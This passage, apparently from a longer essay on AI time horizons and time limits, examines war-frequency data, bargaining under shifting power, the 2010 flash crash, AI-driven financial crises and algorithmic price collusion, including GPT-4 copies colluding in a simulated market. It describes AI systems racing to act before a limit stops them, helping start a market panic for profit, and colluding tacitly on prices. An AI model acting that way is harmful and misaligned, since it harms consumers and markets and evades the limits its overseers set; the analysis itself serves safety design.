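The other side replied that economic growth has never made anyone think faster. There are more people than there were centuries ago, and they are richer, but a meeting of ministers takes about as long. They therefore expected growth to change the rate of major strategic decisions only a little, perhaps by a factor of three, and perhaps downwards, because larger populations are harder to coordinate. There have been too few wars, with too many other causes, for anyone to detect an effect of that size. They expected AI to speed up thought about a thousandfold, which has no historical precedent.

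They also expected faster thought to lead to faster decisions. Each extra bit of time spent on a choice helps less, so an AI that reaches a good judgment in a minute gains little by spending a month on it. And an economy that doubled every few weeks would have to design and build things very quickly, which they thought slow AIs couldn't do.

Both sides agree that AI will produce more good decisions in total, but they disagree about whether the few decisions that start wars would come sooner. A government that can analyse an ultimatum in a second may still wait for its rival's next move, and if the rival waits too, the extra speed changes nothing. If both answer at once, a dispute that used to last a year might be over in a day, and a new one could begin the next day.

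Even the sceptics' guess would matter for a time limit, because an AI that thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a human would do in thirty days what takes a human between ten months and eight years of thinking.

### What the record of wars can show

Historians and statisticians have studied how often wars begin, so we can check the claim that wars did not increase with growth. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (1944), Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and a pioneer of the subject, took a list of wars that began between 1500 and 1931 and counted the years in which no war began, one war began, and so on. The counts closely matched what chance would produce if wars broke out independently of one another at a constant average rate of about 0.69 a year.

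The match doesn't establish that the rate stayed the same over the four centuries, during which the world's population roughly quadrupled. The last column below shows the counts to expect if the rate had climbed steadily over the period to four times its starting level, with the same total number of wars.

| Wars that began in the year | Years observed | Expected at a constant rate | Expected if the rate quadrupled |
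|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 216 | 222 |
| 1 | 142 | 150 | 141 |
| 2 | 48 | 52 | 51 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 or more | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The rising rate fits at least as well as a constant one. These counts ignore the order of the years, so they can't distinguish a constant rate from a substantial increase.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied more recent wars in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using the Correlates of War data, a standard list of modern conflicts. The list contains 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, or about one every two years, and their timing was again consistent with a constant rate. Over the same period the world economy grew more than fiftyfold. If wars had increased in proportion, dozens would have begun every year by the end. Clauset also found that the relatively peaceful decades since 1945 would have to continue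 for another 100 to 140 years before they counted as strong evidence of a lasting change, so a moderate trend in either direction could easily go undetected.

If smaller clashes are counted, however, conflict between countries became more frequent over the twentieth century. In *The Frequency of Wars* (2012), the economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf counted pairs of countries in conflict each year, including conflicts that involved only threats or shows of force. The average rose from 6 a year in 1870–1913 to 17 in the period of the world wars, 31 during the Cold War and 36 in the 1990s. They suggest that economic development may have made it easier for states to wage war, even if it also made them less willing.

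That appears to contradict the sceptics, but the number of countries also roughly quadrupled. Four times as many countries form about sixteen times as many pairs, while conflicts rose only sixfold, so an average pair was in conflict less than half as often. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Steve Pickering made a similar objection in *Wars Are Becoming Less Frequent* (2014), and pointed out that most of the disputes were not wars. But a simple count of pairs is misleading too, because many pairs of countries are too far apart or too weak to fight. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller allowed for this in *Only the Dead* (2019) by comparing the use of force with states' opportunities to use it. He found no general decline from 1815 to the end of the Cold War, and a fall after that.

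More recent conflict counts don't follow economic growth either. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which includes civil wars, recorded fewer conflicts for more than a decade after the Cold War, while the world economy kept growing. In 2024 it recorded 61 conflicts that involved at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946.

So the sceptics are right that wars have not multiplied with output or with the total number of decisions people make. But the same data can't rule out a threefold change and cover no period in which people thought faster, which gives their opponents some support. If the number of states drove the rise in small conflicts, AI might cause more such conflicts by giving more groups the means to fight, whether or not those groups think quickly.

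### How rapid change could start a war

Political scientists have an explanation for war that depends on how fast the balance of power shifts, not on how fast anyone thinks. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states may fight because neither can bind itself to keep a bargain once that balance has shifted. The argument also applies to humans and AIs, since AI abilities may keep growing after the two sides make a deal.

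Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 units to each, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. The stronger state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting. Its rival is catching up, and by next year the stronger state's chance will be only 40%. The rival could then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war. It might promise today to accept less than 50 next year, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. The stronger state can therefore count on at most 50 from peace, so it does better by attacking now.

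If the rival were catching up more slowly, so that the stronger state's chance fell from 70% to 65%, the rival could expect only 35 − 10 = 25 from a later war. The stronger state could keep up to 75 through peace, which is better than 60. In general, attacking early pays when

(fall in the chance of winning) × (value of the prize) > (both sides' costs of war added together).

In the example, the costs add up to 20, so a fall of 30 percentage points leads to war and a fall of 5 does not.

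Now suppose the balance normally shifts by 5 points a year, and the two governments renegotiate once a year. If AI makes technology and industry grow ten times faster, the shift between rounds of talks could reach 50 points, far above the threshold. If the governments also negotiate ten times as often, each round again covers a shift of only 5 points, and the danger returns to its original level. Faster growth is dangerous here because diplomacy fails to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a similar uneven acceleration in research. AI negotiators that both sides trusted could reduce the danger.

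AI could also speed up wars after they start. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez described a future in which combat becomes too fast for humans to respond, so armies have to remove them from decision-making. The guest saw no good answer to how anyone would then control escalation or end the war. Faster combat would not change the number of wars per year, but each war would involve more decisions per day and might end much sooner. A war that took two weeks instead of three years would fit inside a month-long limit, just as the compressed Manhattan Project fitted inside a six-month one.

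### Fast minds in a slow world

Critch's comparison includes actions as well as decisions, and actions are much harder to speed up. A motor, a valve or an aircraft's control surface takes a certain time to move, and it is difficult to control over shorter periods. No signal can travel faster than light, which takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the far side and back. The table shows how long some ordinary intervals would seem to a mind that thinks faster than a person.

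| Speed of thought, compared with a person | Thirty days | A signal to the far side of the Earth and back | An eight-hour lorry journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 months | 1.3 seconds | 3 days |
| 100 times | 8 years | 13 seconds | 1 month |
| 1,000 times | 82 years | 2 minutes | 11 months |
| 10 million times | 820,000 years | 15 days | 9,100 years |

A mind that thought 10 million times faster than a person would have about as much time to think while waiting for its fastest messages as people once had while waiting for letters by ship. It could think through the consequences of an order before a lorry left the depot, but it couldn't make the lorry arrive sooner. It could gain far more from its speed inside a single data centre, where signals cross in less than a millionth of a second and the result of one calculation can feed into the next.

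Amdahl's law, from the discussion of research, also applies to armies. If a government needs 20 days to decide on an invasion and 80 days to move its troops, AI that made the decision instantaneous would shorten the preparations from 100 days to 80. A cyberattack requires moving almost nothing, so the same AI might cut a month of preparation to an hour. Missiles that are ready to launch are more like a cyberattack than an invasion, since they can cross an ocean in about half an hour.

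A fast mind can use the waiting time, so physical delays don't remove the worry. An AI with eleven months to think during a lorry journey could prepare a reply to everything the other side might do when the lorry arrives. It could also run many plans at once. But the other side can prepare too, and with more preparation both might foresee that neither would win a war, and settle instead.

Thoughts per year and consequential events per year can therefore grow at different rates, so a limit on one may not restrict the other well. If designers gave an AI thirty days of its own thinking time, and it thought 1,000 times faster than a person, the limit would run out after 43 minutes. That is too short for a troop movement or almost any useful work that involves waiting for people, but it might be long enough to break into a power grid. A limit of thirty calendar days would allow the useful work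 and the break-in, and give the AI 82 years' worth of thinking in which to plan. Neither limit accounts for how many moves the AI can make in the outside world before the deadline, or how quickly the world responds.

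## Trading: the 2010 flash crash and a program that ran on market volume

Orders in financial markets and the replies to them are electronic messages, so almost nothing has to be slow, and trading sped up years before the current generation of AI. The best-studied example of what can go wrong is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell about 5% in under five minutes and regained nearly all of the loss over the next 15 minutes. According to the official account, a leading part was played by a simple selling program that had no timetable and set its pace by how much everyone else was trading.

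### Selling 9% of the market

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published that account in September 2010 as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It centres on the E-mini, a contract that rises and falls with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because if the market falls, the gain on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares.

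A fund company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted this insurance. Rumours that Greece would default on its debts had already pushed prices down that day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff's description of the program's rule, which was to aim for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. Traders like such rules because a sale that would push prices down sharply in a quiet market may barely move them in a busy one.

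The program finished in about 20 minutes. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) note in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* that two sales of similar size in earlier months had taken five and six hours. Waddell & Reed had also made one of those sales, using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up about 3,300 contracts. |
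| 2:41 to 2:44 | These traders cut their holdings by about 2,000 contracts. In the process they trade nearly 140,000, a third of the market's volume. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts and end up with only about 200 more than before. The price falls a further 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
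| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes, having sold more than half of its contracts since the pause. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the fall. |

High-frequency traders are firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any moment. When they tried to sell the contracts they had bought from the program, there were too few longer-term buyers, so they sold largely to one another. The staff called this "hot-potato" volume.

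The fall spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in four minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). The exchanges cancelled trades that were 60% or more away from the 2:40 price, but anyone whose shares had sold at half price had to accept the loss. So whether a sale had a lasting effect depended on a threshold the exchanges chose afterwards.

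### A clock that other traders could speed up

Each time one fast trader sold a contract to another, the market's volume went up, and the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. The staff wrote that the program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, even though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

In the 14 seconds before the pause, fast traders exchanged about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. The event count was very high, but the risk mostly stayed with the same group of firms. The program's rule was based on the number of trades, regardless of who ended up with the contracts.

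A rough model shows when this kind of feedback gets out of hand. Suppose other business brings in B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to m trades within that minute, counting the program's own sale. Then

volume this minute = B + 0.09 × m × (volume last minute).

If every buyer keeps the contract, m is 1 and volume settles about 10% above B. If each contract changes hands six times, volume settles at a little over twice B. Above about 11 changes of hands, volume never settles, and the program sells more every minute until it runs out of contracts. The same difference separates messages that prompt 0.9 replies each from messages that prompt two. The staff didn't estimate m, and fast traders were also reselling contracts from other sellers, so we can't tell whether m was above or below 11.

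A fixed timetable would have broken the loop. A program selling 75,000 contracts evenly over five hours would sell 250 a minute, however busy the market was. But in a very quiet market, 250 might be a quarter of all trading. The table compares the two rules with a third that always sells the smaller of the two amounts. Normal E-mini volume in 2010 was about 5,000 contracts a minute, and the program's 20-minute sale on 6 May implies an average of over 40,000 a minute while it ran.

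| Contracts traded in the last minute | 9% of that volume | Fixed timetable | Whichever is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 250 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 450 | 250 | 250 |
| 40,000 | 3,600 | 250 | 250 |

Under the combined rule, other traders can slow the sale but can't push it above 250 a minute. The sale might take longer than five hours, which would matter to a company that wants its insurance today.

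Others can also learn a timetable, a weakness that volume rules partly avoid. In *The Volume Clock*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) added up a year of E-mini trading by the second of the minute in which it took place. Around the close of the US stock market, over 8% of each minute's volume came in the first second, compared with less than 2% if trading were spread evenly. Many selling programs worked in one-minute slots and began trading at the start of each slot. A faster program could detect at the start of a minute which way they were trading, and trade ahead of them for the rest of it.

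Hot-potato trading would tighten a time limit counted in events, because other traders' activity would bring the deadline closer. This is the opposite of its effect on the selling program. Suppose an AI system cared only about what happened during the next 830,000 E-mini contracts traded. That period would have lasted nearly three hours on a normal day in 2010, but about 20 minutes on 6 May. A rival could even use up the system's remaining time on purpose by trading back and forth with a partner.

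### How much did the program matter?

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, denied that this one customer caused the crash. The customer's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume. During the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the customer accounted for less than 5% of all sales, and it did more than half of its selling while prices were rising.

The program set its 9% target from the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume would fall below 9% when trading sped up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is 4.5% of the new. Selling under 5% is therefore what the rule would produce in a market that was speeding up very fast, and it doesn't show that the program was holding back.

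Kyle and Obizhaeva tried to calculate how far a sale of this size should move prices. They measure time in each market by the rate at which large new trading decisions arrive, which they call business time. These decisions arrive about every four minutes for a typical share near the bottom of the S&P 500 and about once a second for the US stock market as a whole. One day in the whole market therefore corresponds to about 225 days in the single share, so selling 5% of a day's volume in the whole market is like selling 5% of the share's daily volume every day for 225 days.

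Even with this correction, Kyle and Obizhaeva expected the sale to lower prices by only 0.61%, compared with 0.03% under the older assumption that selling 1% of all shares lowers the price by 1%. The E-mini fell 5.12%. They suggest that speed made up the difference, since the program sold about 15 times faster than normal. In one of their models, the temporary effect on price grows in proportion to speed, which would give a fall of about 9%. A sale of this size could therefore have caused the crash if it went through fast enough, but the calculation is too rough to prove that it did.

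Speed alone doesn't explain the crash well either. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Markets were under stress on both days, and message traffic and price movements were similar for much of the afternoon, but only 6 May had a crash. They agree with the staff that the large sale, the way the program carried it out and the unsettled market together explain the event. In their simulations, another crash becomes more likely as the number of fast traders who use up other people's waiting orders rises relative to the number of slower investors who trade on what shares are worth.

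In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders without intending to carry them out, and alleged that these orders contributed to the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices, and they consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash.

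Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, with the account on each side. Fast traders' holdings followed price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. The fast traders and other short-term middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. These findings support the staff's account, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because the staff drew on an early version of the same research.

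Themis Trading, a brokerage that has long criticised high-frequency trading, blamed the hot-potato trading, which it argued was the reason the program finished in 20 minutes. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, point instead to the traders who normally keep prices in line between markets by buying where prices are lower and selling where they are higher. When those traders stopped, the seller could rely only on buyers in its own market. An article on that research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

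Most of these explanations require both the program and at least one other group of traders. That is awkward for a designer who wants to limit what a system can do, because the 9% rule may have been harmless in most markets on most days, and testing the program by itself would not have revealed the danger.

### Hours, trades and contracts

Counting market time in events is older than electronic trading. In 1967, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and Howard Taylor suggested that price changes follow a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare, when measured over a fixed number of trades. Measured over a fixed number of hours, the same prices make large jumps far more often than they would under a bell curve. Clark (1971), in *A Subordinated Stochastic Process Model with Finite Variance for Speculative Prices*, took a related approach, measuring market time by the volume traded, so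 that a trade of 1,000 contracts counts for more than a trade of one.

A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose each block of 1,000 contracts moves the price up or down at random, typically by 0.1%. In nine hours out of ten, only one block trades. In the tenth, 100 blocks trade. Random moves partly cancel out, so the typical change grows with the square root of the number of blocks. In the busy hour it is 10 × 0.1% = 1%. Over all hours, the typical change (the square root of the mean squared change) is 0.33%. A bell curve fitted to the hourly changes would badly underestimate how often large ones occur.

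| Size of the hourly change | What the fitted bell curve predicts | What this market does |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | Once in about 400 hours | Once in about 32 hours |
| More than 2% | Once in about 700 million hours | Once in about 220 hours |

In an idealized market, price changes over every block would follow the same bell curve. Easley and colleagues compared actual E-mini price changes from 2008 to 2010 over single minutes and over equal slices of volume, each a fiftieth of an average day's volume. The changes over volume slices came closer to a bell curve but still did not match it.

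Easley and colleagues argue that high-frequency traders measure time by trading volume. Such a firm may aim to turn over its holdings every 50,000 contracts, whether that takes hours at night or milliseconds during the day. They expect these firms to keep their advantage even if regulators slow them down, because it comes from reacting to each event as it occurs, as a chess player does, and only partly from speed.

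Mandelbrot saw a limit to the usefulness of event time. If prices behave smoothly on an event clock, he wrote in 1973, then the clock "must flow at random and at a highly variable rate". The uncertainty moves from the size of the price changes to the speed of the clock. In the example above, one can forecast that the next 100 blocks will typically move the price by 1%, but those blocks might take an hour or several days, so the forecast doesn't help anyone who needs to know how much the price will move by tomorrow.

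Easley and colleagues reply that this mattered in 1973, when traders made decisions by the day or the month, but matters much less to a program that decides by volume and never needs to convert back to clock time. That answers the objection for the program but doesn't help the people responsible for it, who work in shifts and have payments due on Friday. A supervisor who learns that an AI system's goals extend only 50,000 events ahead still needs to know how long that is, which nobody can tell them in advance.

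An event clock can count price moves instead of trades. *The Theory of Intrinsic Time* (Glattfelder and Olsen, 2024) describes a clock that advances only when the price moves by a chosen percentage. Set at 1%, it ticks when the price has turned back by 1% from its latest high or low, and again for every further 1% in the same direction. Contracts that pass between firms at an unchanged price don't move it. The E-mini's fall of just over 5% would have advanced it by five ticks in about five minutes, however many contracts had traded. Because this kind of clock measures results, it is harder to advance with empty activity.

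### Price triggers and timed pauses

The mechanism that stopped trading at 2:45:28 also depended on the price. It took effect when a chain of automatic orders was about to push the E-mini more than 6 index points, or a little over half a percent, beyond the price at which the chain began. For the next five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Other contracts had pauses of up to 20 seconds.

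The safeguard uses one unit to decide when to pause trading and another to decide for how long. If the trigger had been a number of trades, hot-potato trading could have set it off on a day when prices were steady. The length of the pause can't be measured in trades, because none happen during it. Lamport pointed out that, for the same reason, a clock that counts only events can't be used to detect that a computer has stopped communicating.

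The five-second pause was too short for most people to do anything useful, but long enough for programs to send new buy orders. It is less clear whether the pause ended the crash. CME Group credits it with giving traders time to provide the missing orders. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in a fund that follows the S&P 500 had been falling further behind, so traders were looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a "late" label, and the recovery started straight afterwards. The pause and the first "late" labels came at nearly the same moment, and Aldrich and colleagues could not yet tell which mattered more, or whether the pause made the correction possible.

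Within weeks, the SEC and the exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares. According to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, the trigger was a price move of 10% or more within five minutes. The time window makes this a limit on speed, so a share can lose 30% in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough for people to follow. Regulators also revised the market-wide rules so that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stopped all trading for 15 minutes. That happened four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

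Traders who know about a trigger may rush to act before it is reached. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and stopped it for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within about a minute, probably because investors feared being unable to sell. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. An AI system could also rush to act if it detects that a limit is about to stop it.

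### Could AI turn a crisis of weeks into one of hours?

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024, revised July 2025), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann predict that once AI systems that learn and plan make the decisions, crises that used to take days or weeks to unfold could take minutes or hours.

They build on a standard model of a bank run. Each investor chooses whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. If too many run, the system breaks. Staying costs c, and pays b if there is no crisis. Running neither costs nor pays anything. Investors have imperfect information about how much the system can withstand, and each has to guess what the others will do.

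AI changes this in three ways. It reads the signs more accurately, so investors switch from staying to running more nearly at the same moment. AI systems also tend to learn from the same data, which makes it easier for them to move together without any agreement. And AI gets out faster. Danielsson and Uthemann represent this by assuming that an AI that tries to run always succeeds, while a human succeeds only with probability p. Because a sale that doesn't go through takes no money out, slow investors do less damage. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, a crisis occurs when the system's resilience (the share of investors whose exit it takes to break it) is below

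(c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ].

Suppose that staying costs 1 and pays 2, so that c/b is 0.5, and that humans get out 60% of the time.

| Share of investors that are AI | A crisis occurs if resilience is below |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A quarter | 35% |
| Half | 40% |
| All | 50% |

A system that breaks when 35% of investors leave is therefore safe when all the investors are human but collapses when half are AI, even though its finances are the same.

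But in this model everyone chooses once, at the same time, so it can show that fast exits make crises more likely but not how long a crisis lasts. For the length of a crisis, Danielsson and Uthemann rely on an informal argument. The first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so anyone who suspects a crisis wants to act before the others do, and AI can both form that suspicion and act on it sooner. They cite the flash crash as a market adjustment that took minutes.

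The assumption that AI always gets out is also too strong when everyone uses AI. At the low point on 6 May, buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, so not everyone could have sold, however fast they were. If fast sellers get in one another's way, the figure in the bottom row of the table should be below 50%, and might be close to the figure for humans alone.

There is better evidence that bank runs have become shorter, although AI had little to do with it. When the American bank Washington Mutual failed in 2008, depositors had taken out $16.7 billion over about ten days. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, many of whom knew one another and could move money online, took out over $40 billion in one day, and the bank expected another $100 billion to go the next morning. The idea that AI will shorten runs to minutes or hours is still a forecast.

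If it is right, a short horizon would protect markets less than it does now. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible by the end of the day could profit from the first day of a two-week crisis, but it would have no reason to influence the rest. If the whole crisis took an hour, the system would have reason to influence all of it, and could sell beforehand, help start the panic, buy back at the bottom and take its profit before the market closed.

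Some programs already work on this pattern over much shorter periods. Easley and colleagues describe predatory algorithms whose only special knowledge is that their own trades are likely to set off a mechanism in the market. A fall in the price may trigger stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a share drops to a certain level, and those sales push the price down further. Easley and colleagues compare this with the speculators who knew what the British government would have to do to defend the pound, and so were able to force it out of a European exchange-rate agreement in September 1992. Barak and Edelman doubt long-range planning because systems with many interacting agents are too chaotic to predict, but that gives little reassurance here, since a stop-loss order responds to a given price the same way every time.

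Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that trading pauses will be enough. Pauses have worked against simpler programs, but an AI that expects a pause in one market could move its selling to another. In the formula, a pause helps to the extent that it lowers AI's chance of getting out. If half the investors are AI and a pause cuts that chance from 100% to 80%, the threshold falls from 40% to 35%. If the AI avoids the pause completely, the threshold stays at 40%. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect human supervision to fail under competition, because a firm that removes people from the decision can act sooner.

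They recommend that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically once prices have fallen by a set amount, because an AI-driven crisis may end before a committee can hold its first call. Programs with information about this floor would have no reason to bet on prices falling below it. They could still profit from causing a smaller fall, and a program fast enough to cause one in an afternoon might cause several before the market closed.

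## Pricing: what changes when competing programs interact more often

Unlike traders in the flash crash, who could not see whom they were dealing with, two shops that sell the same goods face the same rival every day and can respond to its last move. If each expects a price cut to start a price war, they can keep prices above the competitive level (the level they would settle at if they met only once) without making an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. The threat of a price war works better when the rival can respond sooner, so a pricing program may have reason to behave differently when repricing speeds up, even if its goal stays the same.

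### How faster responses keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell identical headphones. If both charge a high price, they share 100 units of profit in each period between price changes, so each earns 50. A shop that undercuts the other by a penny takes nearly all the customers and earns about 100, but only until the other shop can respond. Then a price war leaves both with no profit.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the shop cares about later profit. If it discounts the future at a rate r per year, and the shops change prices every Δ years, then profit one period later counts for a fraction

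δ = exp(−r × Δ)

of its full value. Keeping the price high is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + …, which adds up to 50 / (1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 100. So the high price can last if δ is at least 0.5. As Δ shrinks, δ approaches 1 and the condition becomes easier to meet.

With n shops, one that undercuts the others takes the whole market instead of 1/n of it, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threat can therefore restrain at most 1 / (1 − δ) shops. The table compares a firm that discounts future profit at 10% a year with a seller that values profit half as much for each month it is delayed.

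| Time between price changes | δ at 10% a year | δ for the impatient seller | Most impatient sellers the threat can restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.905 | 0.0002 | None |
| One month | 0.992 | 0.5 | 2 |
| One day | 0.9997 | 0.977 | 44 |
| One hour | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 1,053 |

The ordinary firm is patient enough to collude with one rival even if prices change only once a year. Speed matters more for the impatient seller, which is closer to an AI system with a short horizon. Its goal looks no further ahead when it reprices every hour, but more of the rival's response now falls within the time it cares about. (The last column is a ceiling. A thousand shops would find it very hard to settle on a price without talking.)

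Designers could avoid this by fixing δ per price change instead of r per month. A seller with δ = 0.4 per price change would undercut its one rival whether they changed prices monthly or hourly. But more frequent price changes would shorten the seller's horizon in calendar time, as faster steps do with a fixed γ in reinforcement learning.

### Why a deadline might not prevent collusion

A thirty-day limit may work differently from gradual discounting, because profit on day 30 counts in full and profit on day 31 counts for nothing. In the textbook argument, both shops undercut at the last price change because no later period remains in which to punish them. Both can foresee this, so neither has anything to lose by undercutting one period earlier, and the same reasoning carries back to the first day. The result is the same for 30 price changes as for 43,200 (one a minute), so if the argument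 were right, a hard deadline would stop collusion at any speed.

The argument needs strong assumptions. Each shop must know when the last price change falls. A shop that instead always sees a 90% chance of another round is in the same position as one that discounts future profit by a factor of 0.9 per round. A single round must also have only one stable outcome, or the shops can threaten to end on the worse one. Each shop must also be certain that its rival will follow the same reasoning to the end.

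A little doubt about the rival is enough to change the result. Suppose each shop thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is a simple program that keeps the high price until someone undercuts it. With n periods left, a shop that does the same can expect to earn at least 0.05 × 50 × n = 2.5n, even if every other type of rival would undercut at once. Undercutting now earns at most 100 and then starts a price war, so keeping the high price is better whenever more than 40 periods remain. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson published a general version of this argument in 1982.

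If the shops reprice daily, a thirty-day limit contains only 30 periods, and this argument gives them no reason to keep prices high. If they reprice hourly, it contains 720 periods, and the high price lasts for more than 28 days. If they reprice every minute, the high price lasts until the final 40 minutes. With 5% doubt, repricing speed almost entirely determines how long the high price lasts before a hard deadline, although the textbook argument suggested it made no difference.

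People behave more like this than like the textbook. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) describes an experiment by Friedman and Oprea in which pairs played a 60-second game with the same temptation to cheat. Players who could change their action only once hardly cooperated. When they could change it almost continuously, the median rate of cooperation reached 90%, even though the game still ended after 60 seconds.

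### Programs that learned to collude

The theory predicts when high prices can last, but not whether programs would learn to set them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that defeated the one-day limit in Krueger's experiment. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the period before. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

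The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and continued each one until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. The programs' profits typically reached 70% to 90% on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what a single owner of both firms would earn. The figure fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might not have learned that undercutting was profitable. So the researchers tested for collusion by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases, typically reducing the first program's discounted profit by 3% or 4%.

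The programs discounted profit by a factor of 0.95 per period, so profit about 14 periods ahead counted half as much as current profit. If a period lasted one minute, that would be about 14 minutes. A goal with a horizon of only minutes can therefore support collusion, as long as the punishment also arrives within minutes.

Calvano and colleagues also varied the discount factor. At 0.35 the profit gain was only 16%, not much above the 12% that could appear just because the programs had to choose from a fixed list of prices. If a seller with a discount factor of 0.35 when repricing once a day switched to repricing 20 times a day and discounted time at the same rate, its factor per period would be the twentieth root of 0.35, or about 0.95. In the simulations, profits were roughly competitive at 0.35, while the gain at 0.95 was 85%.

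Critics doubt that these programs could learn to collude in a real market. Learning took between about 400,000 and several million periods, because Q-learning updates its estimate for only one combination of prices at a time. Calvano and colleagues accept that learning could take several years or more, even with periods of a few minutes. No firm would let a program experiment with its prices for that long. The researchers reply that profits start to rise well before learning finishes, and that firms could train programs in simulation, where a whole session takes a few seconds.

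Training in simulation helps only partly, because each pair of programs settles on its own way of coordinating. When the researchers matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### Language models need less practice

Language models learn from a lot of text before they set any prices, so they don't have to discover price wars by trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in nearly the same simulated market. In each period, a model saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that its rival was a computer.

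The experiment had 21 sessions of 300 periods for each of two versions of the instructions. With both versions, prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level. One version mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The other, which only repeated the importance of profit, led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

The table converts the lengths of both experiments into ordinary time. For Q-learning it uses 850,000 periods, the average for settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried.

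| Time between price changes | Q-learning, 850,000 periods | Language models, 300 periods |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2,300 years | 10 months |
| One hour | 97 years | 12.5 days |
| Five minutes | 8 years | 25 hours |
| One second | 10 days | 5 minutes |

Faster repricing and better models both lead pricing programs to collude sooner. A shop that replaced a Q-learning program with a language model could reach high prices within a thirty-day limit, even while repricing at an ordinary speed.

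To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to early periods, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The model then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars can raise its prices. That concern probably isn't the whole explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war, though most of those were about avoiding one.

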